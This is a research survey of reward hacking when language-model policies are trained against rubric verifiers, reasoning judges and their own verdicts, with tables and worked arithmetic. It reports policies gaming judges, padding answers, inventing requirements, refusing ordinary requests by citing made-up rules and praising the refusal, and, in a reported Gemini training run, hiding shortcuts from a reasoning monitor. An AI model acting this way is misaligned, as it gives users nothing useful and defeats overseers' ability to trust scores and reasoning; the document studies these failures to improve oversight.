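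An audit can also account for how training will use the verifier's errors. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a stronger verifier rechecks some responses during training. From a fixed set of responses at the start of each run, the researchers calculated whether the updates would, on balance, still favor wrongly accepted responses. In 33 of 39 runs, this calculation correctly predicted whether exploitation would be suppressed. It requires correctness labels from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that without such information, no correction to training can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted responses without risking the loss of correct ones.

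Even a good audit of the starting policy can go out of date. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from stronger ones. They note that nobody has directly measured how much such a shift causes static audits to understate exploitation during reinforcement learning.

Repairing the flaws an audit finds can still leave others. In another study in the survey, researchers searched for short strings that judges wrongly accepted and fine-tuned the judges to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that wrongly accepted answers had caused in earlier runs. But a new search found other strings that the repaired judges accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time.

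## A weak and a strong verifier in medical and science training

A program can compute which features decided an access request, but not whether medical advice is sound. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), at the data company Scale AI, studied this harder case in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong rubric verifier, and had three frontier models grade the results. They distinguish cases where the verifier marks a criterion as met when it isn't from cases where it applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something that matters.

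### What a rubric pays for

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric rewards for medicine and science. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150, because rapid full correction is risky.

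The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining the partial correction, 3 for showing the steps and the adjusted dose, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting the base deficit. It takes off 1 point if the answer gives the full amount without mentioning the risk. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data and recommends all 780 without a warning scores (5 + 3 − 1)/22, or 32 percent. A one-line answer with only the safe dose scores 5/22, or 23 percent. The dangerous answer wins even though the verifier has made no mistake. (In their own runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these numbers with a fixed weight for each category of criterion.)

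### The verifiers before and during training

Mahmoud and colleagues ran four main experiments, one for each combination of domain and verifier. In each, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts and machine-written rubrics from RubricHub. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used for training, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all given the same grading instructions as the training verifier.

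Before training, the team audited the verifiers on the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts per domain, taking the panel's majority vote as correct. During training, they tracked the exploitation rate, which is the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. Suppose the verifier credits 8 criteria on an early answer, and the same 8 plus 5 more on a later answer to the same prompt. If all three panel members reject 3 of those 5, the exploitation rate is 60 percent. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

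| Verifier and domain | Agreement with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly denied | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | stays at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | stays at 19–28% |

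The 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, which were trained only in medicine with the weak verifier, earned higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter policy. But their exploitation rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, so using a more capable policy did not protect against exploitation.

### Why a 10 percent error rate allows mostly wrong credit

The first three percentages in each row add up to 100, so the false-positive rate of 10.3 percent is a share of all verdicts, including the many correct rejections. If the untrained policy's answers meet 300 of 1,000 criteria, which is close to the measured share, the weak medical verifier misses 68 of these and wrongly credits 103 others. It therefore credits 335 criteria, and 31 percent of those credits are wrong before training begins.

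Suppose training leads the verifier to credit 100 more criteria, 65 of them wrongly, and changes nothing else. Wrong credits rise from 103 to 168, or 16.8 percent of all verdicts, and agreement with the panel falls from 82.9 to 76.4 percent. The verifier would look somewhat worse in a second audit, although nearly two thirds of the policy's gains were false.

The policy also gains new credit on the criteria that its earlier answers failed, which are not representative of all the criteria. Many of these are hard to meet but easy to approximate. Judges differ most on contested criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of 18 judges whose balanced accuracy on the harder half of disputed rubric items ranged from 56 to 85 percent.

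The rise in the exploitation rate doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is cheating more. If one stretch of training adds 60 correct credits and 40 wrong ones, the rate is 40 percent. If a later stretch adds 20 correct and 40 wrong, the rate is 67 percent, even though the number of wrong credits is the same. Something like this probably happened in the weak medical run. The panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training verifier's score kept rising to the end. Even then, the policy met far more criteria than the untrained model, so training with the weak verifier had still improved it.

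These figures depend on the panel, which the team checked against medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per domain. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight and is 100 at perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both domains, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong verifier therefore matched the experts' labels about as well as the panel members did, and some of the new credit that the panel rejected may have been correct. The answers in this check came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the experts never judged answers from a policy trained to satisfy a verifier. Each configuration also had only one training run.

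### The same kinds of mistake throughout

To see how the verifiers went wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 diagnose each wrongly credited criterion in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. Three kinds of error recurred:

- The verifier gives full credit for part of a compound criterion. If the criterion asks for three warning signs with an explanation of each, it accepts a bare list.
- It treats something implied as stated. An answer recommends a test without saying why, and the verifier credits the missing reason.
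- It accepts a related concept, or mere discussion of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The proportions of these errors stayed about the same during training. The policy apparently produced more of the near misses that the verifier had accepted from the start, rather than discovering one dramatic trick like the "python" answers in the arithmetic experiments. However, the diagnoses could not have revealed a pattern specific to one topic, such as leniency about a particular disease, because GPT-5.4 had instructions to describe only the logical structure of each failure and never its topic.

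HealthBench provides a partly independent check, because physicians wrote its criteria and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter, but this doesn't match its own scores). With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450. Most of the final gap between the runs therefore comes from improvement that the weak-verifier run never achieved, and the rest comes from that run's decline after step 200.

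The decline can be much steeper. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about research literature, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak within 600 steps. They tried removing a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no criterion counted every time. With about half the criteria removed, the average score late in training was 57.4 instead of 50.4, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

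### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running a frontier panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled answers. They then computed how probable the same policy found those answers with the rubric in view and with the question alone. The self-internalization gap is

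average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it.

If a typical token has probability 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. If the probability without the rubric rises to 0.45, the gap narrows to −0.11, meaning the policy has become more likely to write the rubric-guided answer without seeing the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifiers, the gap narrowed at first but began to widen in mid-training, when the panel's score also stalled. In the medical runs, the gap was best at the same checkpoint as the panel's score for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 75 steps earlier for the one with 32 billion. A developer who stopped where the gap was best would have lost at most 0.13 percent of the panel's score, compared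 with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for one who relied on the training verifier. The gap therefore tracked the panel's score well, although using it to decide when to stop gained little in these runs.

The signal works only if the rubric-guided answers stay good, and they did. In medicine, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when given the rubric, about twice the trained policy's best score without it. Much of the policy's shortfall came from not having the grading criteria, and without them a policy can raise its chances of meeting them by mentioning more.

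### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

The self-internalization gap can't detect a fault in the rubric itself, because its standard is an answer written to satisfy that rubric. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rubric that requires an answer to name Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia still gets full marks. They try to repair such rubrics before training by having one model write bad answers that pass every criterion and another revise the criteria to catch them.

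Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this fault in the policy trained with the strong medical verifier by comparing it with the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

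| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, and the share of the others met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As answers to a prompt met more presence criteria, they also contained more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to have come mainly from answers making more claims.

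The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the reversal. When judging without the rubric, the panel had to rate conciseness, count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A reader who values thoroughness might have rated the trained policy higher. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with other policies and judges. In science, however, one judge almost always preferred the trained policy and another usually preferred the original. In writing, both judges preferred the trained policy.

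*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also disputes the cause. Its medical policy answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both criteria physicians wrote for the case, one of which required that a referral to emergency care not be too wordy or unclear. The paper attributes this to the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision. Before any training, adding the name of a relevant item to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9.

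The researchers then trained with different rewards and measured appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria that training never used.

| Training reward | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all in a group must hold | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 |
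| Rewritten groups plus that criterion | 43.1 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss without changing a word of the criteria, so omission can't be the only cause. But adding one missing criterion recovered nearly as much, and the two repairs together did better than either, which suggests that they address largely different faults. (The added criterion asks for nearly what the test measures, so its benefit may not carry over to other tests.)

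Shorter answers alone barely helped, so padding was only part of the problem. Some evaluations now penalize length directly. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a formula to HealthBench Hard that deducts 7.8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. This removes the reward for padding from the reported score, but an answer of the right length can still leave out the emergency referral.

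A stronger verifier reduced the harm in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality, made without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Even in science, however, the policy trained with the strong verifier won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with its starting model.

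## Reasoning judges and policies that also fool other judges

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score are better for training, since they are usually more accurate than judges that answer at once. They used a reference judge to measure the results. Training with some of the reasoning judges produced policies that the reference judge rated very highly, but these policies had learned to fool it too.

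### Equal agreement and opposite results

The design follows the 2022 experiments with a gold judge, except that the gold judge here is itself a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores. There were three kinds of training judge:

- Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly.
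- Distilled reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score. A round of reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's, which mostly taught them to finish in the right format.
- Undistilled reasoning judges had only the reinforcement learning, so they learned from the gold judge's scores without seeing its reasoning.

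The team used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out responses. Alpha compares the squared differences between two judges' scores with the squared differences expected if the scores were paired at random. On a 100-point scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so a score of 86 means the squared differences are 14 percent of the chance level.

Each judge then supplied the reward for GRPO training of up to 1,200 steps. The starting policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts. Policies earned high scores from nearly all the training judges, but the gold judge's scores went in different directions.

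| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | low |
| 4B, undistilled reasoning | 85.10 | low |
| 8B, undistilled reasoning | 85.99 | low |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.94 | high |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.34 | high |

The distilled 4B judge and the undistilled 8B judge agreed with the gold judge equally well, yet gold scores rose when policies were trained against the distilled judge and collapsed when they were trained against the undistilled one. Size can't explain this, because distillation made the same difference at both sizes. The 14B judge, using rubrics the gold judge had written for each prompt, had the highest agreement, but policies exploited it too.

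The 738 test responses and the judges' training data came from the same collection of responses written by other models. None of the test responses came from a policy trained against a judge, so the agreement figures, like those from any static audit, don't measure how accurately the judges score responses optimized to please them.

### Judge size, reasoning length and the KL penalty

Larger non-reasoning judges generally delayed the decline in gold scores and allowed a higher peak. But all three policies eventually exploited the judge severely at every judge size up to 14 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this when the team trained the Llama policy with the 14B non-reasoning judge. Gold scores fell at all four penalty weights they tried, which were between 0.001 and 0.1.

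Reasoning did not make small judges reliable to train against. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold score and declined less than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but they still declined. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning led to only limited gains in gold score, while the scores it gave rose quickly.

To vary the amount of reasoning, the team had the gold judge reason at three levels of effort and distilled an 8B judge from each. For the two lower levels, they kept only examples where the gold judge reached the same decision as at high effort, so the main difference was the reasoning text. (The low-effort judge also had about a quarter fewer examples.)

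| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training scores fastest and lost the most under the gold judge. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge were stronger, particularly those from Qwen2.5, though weaker on average than those trained with the high-effort judge. Across the three effort levels, agreement and gold score rose together. But the medium-effort judge's agreement of 85.99 equals that of the undistilled 8B judge, whose policies the gold judge rated poorly.

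Long reasoning takes a lot of compute during training because the judge has to reason about every sampled response. The team used as many GPUs to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy.

### What the high gold scores consisted of

When policies were trained with the distilled judges, their gold scores rose slowly, then jumped somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. The team read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the distilled 4B judge and found the same pattern throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on personal habits, and cited a rule against them that it had invented. It then praised the refusal in a passage formatted to look separate from the response.

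This is a much more harmful version of the self-praising line from the medical example, because an unwarranted refusal gives the user nothing. The gold judge still gave such outputs high scores. In the published example, it treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the refusal was correct and gave it a 9. Writing out its reasoning didn't help because the judge never checked where the rule came from.

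The gold judge's instructions already told it to rate any output crafted to win a high score as very poor, and marked where the response began and ended. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, eventually targeting this exact pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The distilled and undistilled judges both produced policies that exploited them, but the gold judge could detect the failure only in policies trained with the undistilled judges. This is likely because the distilled judges had copied the gold judge's way of reasoning, including its tendency to accept an invented rule, so whatever fooled them also fooled the gold judge. The undistilled judges had learned the same scores by other means and had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share.

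Liu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about distillation. They say a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective, and suggest that supervising the process, rather than only the outcome, can be critical. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) supports part of this, arguing that a judge trained only on verdicts can reach the right verdict through faulty logic. It adds a reward for giving the reasons that people gave. Undistilled judges may well be easier to mislead for this reason, but the outputs show that distillation did not make the judge robust. The slow rise in gold scores before the jump could have been real improvement, though the only evidence for that comes from the gold judge.

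### The exploit on a public benchmark

The team also tested the Llama policies on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. This benchmark differs from the training set-up in its judge, prompts and use of pairwise comparison. The scores below are win rates in percent, adjusted for length and formatting.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
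| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |

The policy that had learned to refuse won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons, placing it above Gemini 2.5. It did much worse on the hard prompts, which are mostly questions about software and mathematics.

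The other Llama policy was trained with a distilled 8B reasoning judge that compared two responses at a time. This judge picked the gold judge's preferred response 94.8 percent of the time, versus 90.0 percent for a non-reasoning version. As in the pointwise experiments, evaluation with the gold judge showed high scores for the policy trained with the reasoning judge and severe exploitation of the non-reasoning judge.

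The policy instead learned to add requirements the user had never stated and then satisfy them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own, which counted against the other answer. Correcting for style can't remove an exploit that works mainly through what the response claims. Without the adjustment for length and formatting, this policy won 99.2 percent of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2 percent of the hard ones. The adjustment lowered those scores by 8 and 11 points but raised the refusing policy's creative-writing score from 85.6 to 89.6.

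The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 transferred less well to Arena-Hard, which the team attributes to differences between the starting models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this test doesn't show whether the outputs would fool another developer's judge.

### How much a second judge's approval is worth

The additive model shows what a comparison between two judges can detect. Let q be the true quality of a response, s the error that both judges make, and a and b the errors that each makes alone:

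training judge's score = q + s + a

reference judge's score = q + s + b

difference = a − b.

The shared error cancels when one judge's score is subtracted from the other's. If the judges' separate errors, a and b, are zero, both judges give a 9 to a response with a quality of 1 and a shared error of 8, and also to a response with a quality of 9 and no error. A widening gap between the judges' scores is therefore good evidence of exploitation, but a small gap is weak evidence of quality.

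Suppose half of a policy's high-scoring responses are good and the other half have fooled the training judge. A second judge approves 90 percent of the good ones. If it also approves 10 percent of the bad ones, then 90 percent of the responses it approves are good. If it shares the first judge's errors and approves 80 percent of the bad ones, only 53 percent are good, barely more than the original half. The second judge's usefulness therefore depends on how often it approves responses that fooled the first, which its accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't measure.

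Judges share many errors even before a policy is optimized against them. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the same 400 pairs of responses. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. These figures imply that when one judge picked the wrong response, each of the others also did about 60 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if their errors were independent. Errors were about as correlated among frontier judges from different developers as among three Gemini models.

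The errors of frontier judges and smaller open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. But the smaller judges were wrong on about a third of all pairs, so they would still repeat more than 40 percent of a frontier judge's errors. A useful second judge must be highly accurate and make different errors from the first, and in these tests judges rarely did both.

Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, treating the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges, and having the models reason step by step did not change this substantially.

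Exploits learned against one judge vary in how well they transfer to others. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics against judges that saw no reference answer and did not write out their reasoning. The exploits were fluent solutions containing a mistake. Wang then gave a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Transfer was scored on a scale where 0 means that these answers pass no more often than ordinary wrong answers and 1 means that they all pass. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.05 or less. Those that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, though the 7B figures include some correct answers that the grading program had misread.

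Exploits that work on a stronger judge may therefore be more likely to fool other judges than exploits of a weak one. This is tentative, because Wang tested transfer to only one judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a policy on judgments from its own model family, and the resulting answers raised another family's rate of accepting wrong answers from 35 percent to more than 60 percent.

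### Whether reasoning judges train better policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking in a later experiment, which used an online version of DPO to train policies to write stories. The gold judge was a 32B model trained to predict, without reasoning, which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. The training judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to answer directly, while others reasoned first and learned through reinforcement learning on the verdict alone.

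At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge rated the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge higher. The average gap at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67 percent of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the other policies. When a 4B reasoning judge was trained for 300 steps instead of 250, its accuracy rose from 79.2 to 82.3 percent, but the later version trained a worse policy.

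The two experiments don't directly contradict each other. The reasoning judges that did poorly in the story experiment resemble the undistilled judges at Meta and Yale, which also did poorly. In both experiments, the judges most like the gold judge did best. They had copied its reasoning in the experiment where it reasoned, and answered directly in the one where it didn't. Raychev and colleagues suggest that preferences shared with the gold judge may explain part of their result.

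Their outputs also give some reason for doubt. In one setting with a non-reasoning judge, 94 percent of the stories at the policy's peak opened with the same line. When a different Qwen model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from policies trained with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. Neither experiment used human ratings to compare the final policies, so it is still unclear whether reasoning makes a judge a better reward when the reference doesn't favour one kind of judge.

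When judges differ widely in accuracy, their accuracy still gives some indication of how easily policies will fool them. Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge that Wang tested, the chance that a judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one ranged from 68 to 89 percent. Policies generally fooled the more accurate judges less (rank correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang measured accuracy on the policies' own answers before training. The agreement figures at Meta and Yale came from other models' answers, and they differed by less than five points for the judges in the first table. Even the best of Wang's judges went from accepting about a fifth of wrong answers to accepting about half.

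Another approach, used in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), has a critic argue against the policy's answer before a weaker judge decides. On mathematics problems, a policy trained without the critic quickly learned to exploit the judge, while debate kept the judge useful throughout training and led to higher peak accuracy. The critic needs its own constraints, because otherwise it can learn to exploit the judge.

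## Models scored by the judge they were trained against

Evaluating a policy with the same judge whose scores it was trained on is circular. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so the score would rise whether the answers improved or only exploited the judge's biases better.

Google reported a case of this in October 2026. The safety report introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent rarer, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have recorded an improvement. But in the same passage, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by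 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* measures how far a model's scores can diverge from its true accuracy when it judges its own answers. Zhou tested Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where every problem has one whole-number answer. In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 training problems four times each, then scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as a pass. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers that had passed over answers to the same problem that had failed. To find the true accuracy, Zhou compared the final model's answers with the answer key on 1,319 separate test problems. The key never appeared in a prompt or a reward.

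Zhou also suppressed the model's reasoning by switching off its thinking mode and requiring only a final answer and a trace in a fixed format. Accuracy on GSM8K was then 21 percent, so there were many wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly pass. With its reasoning left on, the same model scores 84 percent on a related problem set.

Over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6 to an average of 93.8 percent. True accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

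The same weights wrote and judged the answers, so training might have made the judge more lenient. Zhou checked this by having the original, untrained model judge the new answers. On a subset of 128 problems, it passed 65 percent of the wrong answers written before training and 89 percent of those written afterward, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones and cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

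In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions by having it check its own responses against a list of requirements. Its reward rose, but its score on a program-graded test fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent within 400 steps. They attribute this to the judge drifting toward answering yes to everything. Stabilizing the training required labeled examples for the judge and a penalty on inflated approval.

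As a control, Zhou kept the algorithm and data but rewarded exact answers instead of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the matching run on the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. The widening gap therefore came from the reward rather than DPO. Even perfect rewards raised accuracy by only 3 points, so with reasoning suppressed, becoming more convincing was nearly the only way for this policy to score higher.

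### The gap and its ceiling

Let a be the policy's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the judge passes and F the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

pass rate = aT + (1 − a)F

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T).

Before training, a was 0.209, T was 0.964 and F was 0.651. The pass rate was therefore 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716, and the gap between it and accuracy was 0.507. This bias was already large, but the judge's verdicts still carried some information, because right answers passed more often than wrong ones by 31 percentage points. In one of the runs, training raised F to 0.906 and left T almost unchanged, which cut that difference to 6 points. A pass was then almost no evidence that an answer was right. Before training, 28 percent of the answers that passed were right, compared with 21 percent of all answers. Afterward, the figures were 21 and 20 percent.

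F is a pass rate, so it can't exceed 1, and the gap can't exceed 1 − a. Zhou presents this as a falsifiable bound, but it holds for every judge at any given moment. The empirical claim is that training doesn't change accuracy, so the starting accuracy sets the ceiling in advance.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers passed after training |
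|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| 4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

(TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. The gap there is negative because the judge failed more right answers than it passed wrong ones.)

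High accuracy helps mainly because it leaves the judge few errors to reward. In the third row, the judge still passed more than half of the wrong answers, but only about one answer in six was wrong, so the wrong answers that passed made up roughly 0.16 × 0.54 = 0.09 of all answers. The training signal is also better, because training reinforces fewer mistakes relative to correct answers. With the starting values of T and F, the share of passing answers that are wrong falls from 72 percent at 21 percent accuracy to 12 percent at 84 percent accuracy.

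Zhou found that the product (1 − a)F, which can be computed before training, ranked the settings by how badly they went wrong. A Llama model that passed only 13 percent of its own wrong answers showed a weaker effect. A Gemma model with a looser judge inflated its pass rate by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two, so the outcome also depends on chance.

### High accuracy can be temporary

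Self-judged training can work even when starting accuracy is low, provided the model is able to produce better answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K with itself as the judge and let it write out its solutions. The reward was the log-probability that the model, with its current weights, would answer "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, nearly matching a run that used the answer key.

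When they continued training well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or insisting that it was the only logical conclusion. The gap between reward and accuracy could have been at most 10 points when accuracy was 90 percent, but the largest possible gap grew as accuracy fell. A developer who had stopped when accuracy peaked would have kept the gain, but could not have identified the peak from the reward.

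Averaging the model's verdicts with those of three frozen models from other families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer on 10 percent of the training prompts did prevent it, and 1 percent worked almost as well. Such a small share may not be enough elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

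Replacing verdicts with a vote still lets the model influence its own reward if the vote changes along with the model. Yue and Vance fixed their model's votes before training began, but most such methods take a new vote at each step. In one such run in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why this collapse appears only when training uses many problems. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so a chance push toward one answer on one problem spreads to the others, and each vote strengthens the push as long as the model is unsure of its answers. In the end the model often gives the same answer to every problem, and the vote is unanimous.

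### Errors that other judges also accept

One safeguard is to have different judges grade the trained model. Zhou gave the answers from one run to four judges that had no part in training. The last column shows how much more often each judge passed right answers than wrong ones, in percentage points.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before and after training | Advantage of right answers, before and after |
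|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimous | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 |

Every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the policy had trained only on Qwen's verdicts. Llama's verdicts lost about as much of their value as the other judges' did. It looks the least affected in the middle column, but it also passed fewer of the right answers than before. Checking answers with another developer's model gave little protection, as was also the case with the policies that learned to fool a stronger gold judge.

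Requiring a pass from judges of all three families still let through 55 percent of the wrong answers in the mildest of three runs, and 65 percent on average across the runs. Shared errors explain part of this failure, but the larger problem was that training had raised each judge's own error rate. Even if the three judges had erred independently at the rates in the table, they would all have passed 47 percent of the wrong answers after training, compared with 24 percent before.

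Zhou then used the unanimous verdict of the three judges as the reward. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41 to 73 percent, while accuracy didn't change. The share that passed a fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, also rose, from 56 to 85 percent, even though that judge played no part in the reward.

### Answering before judging

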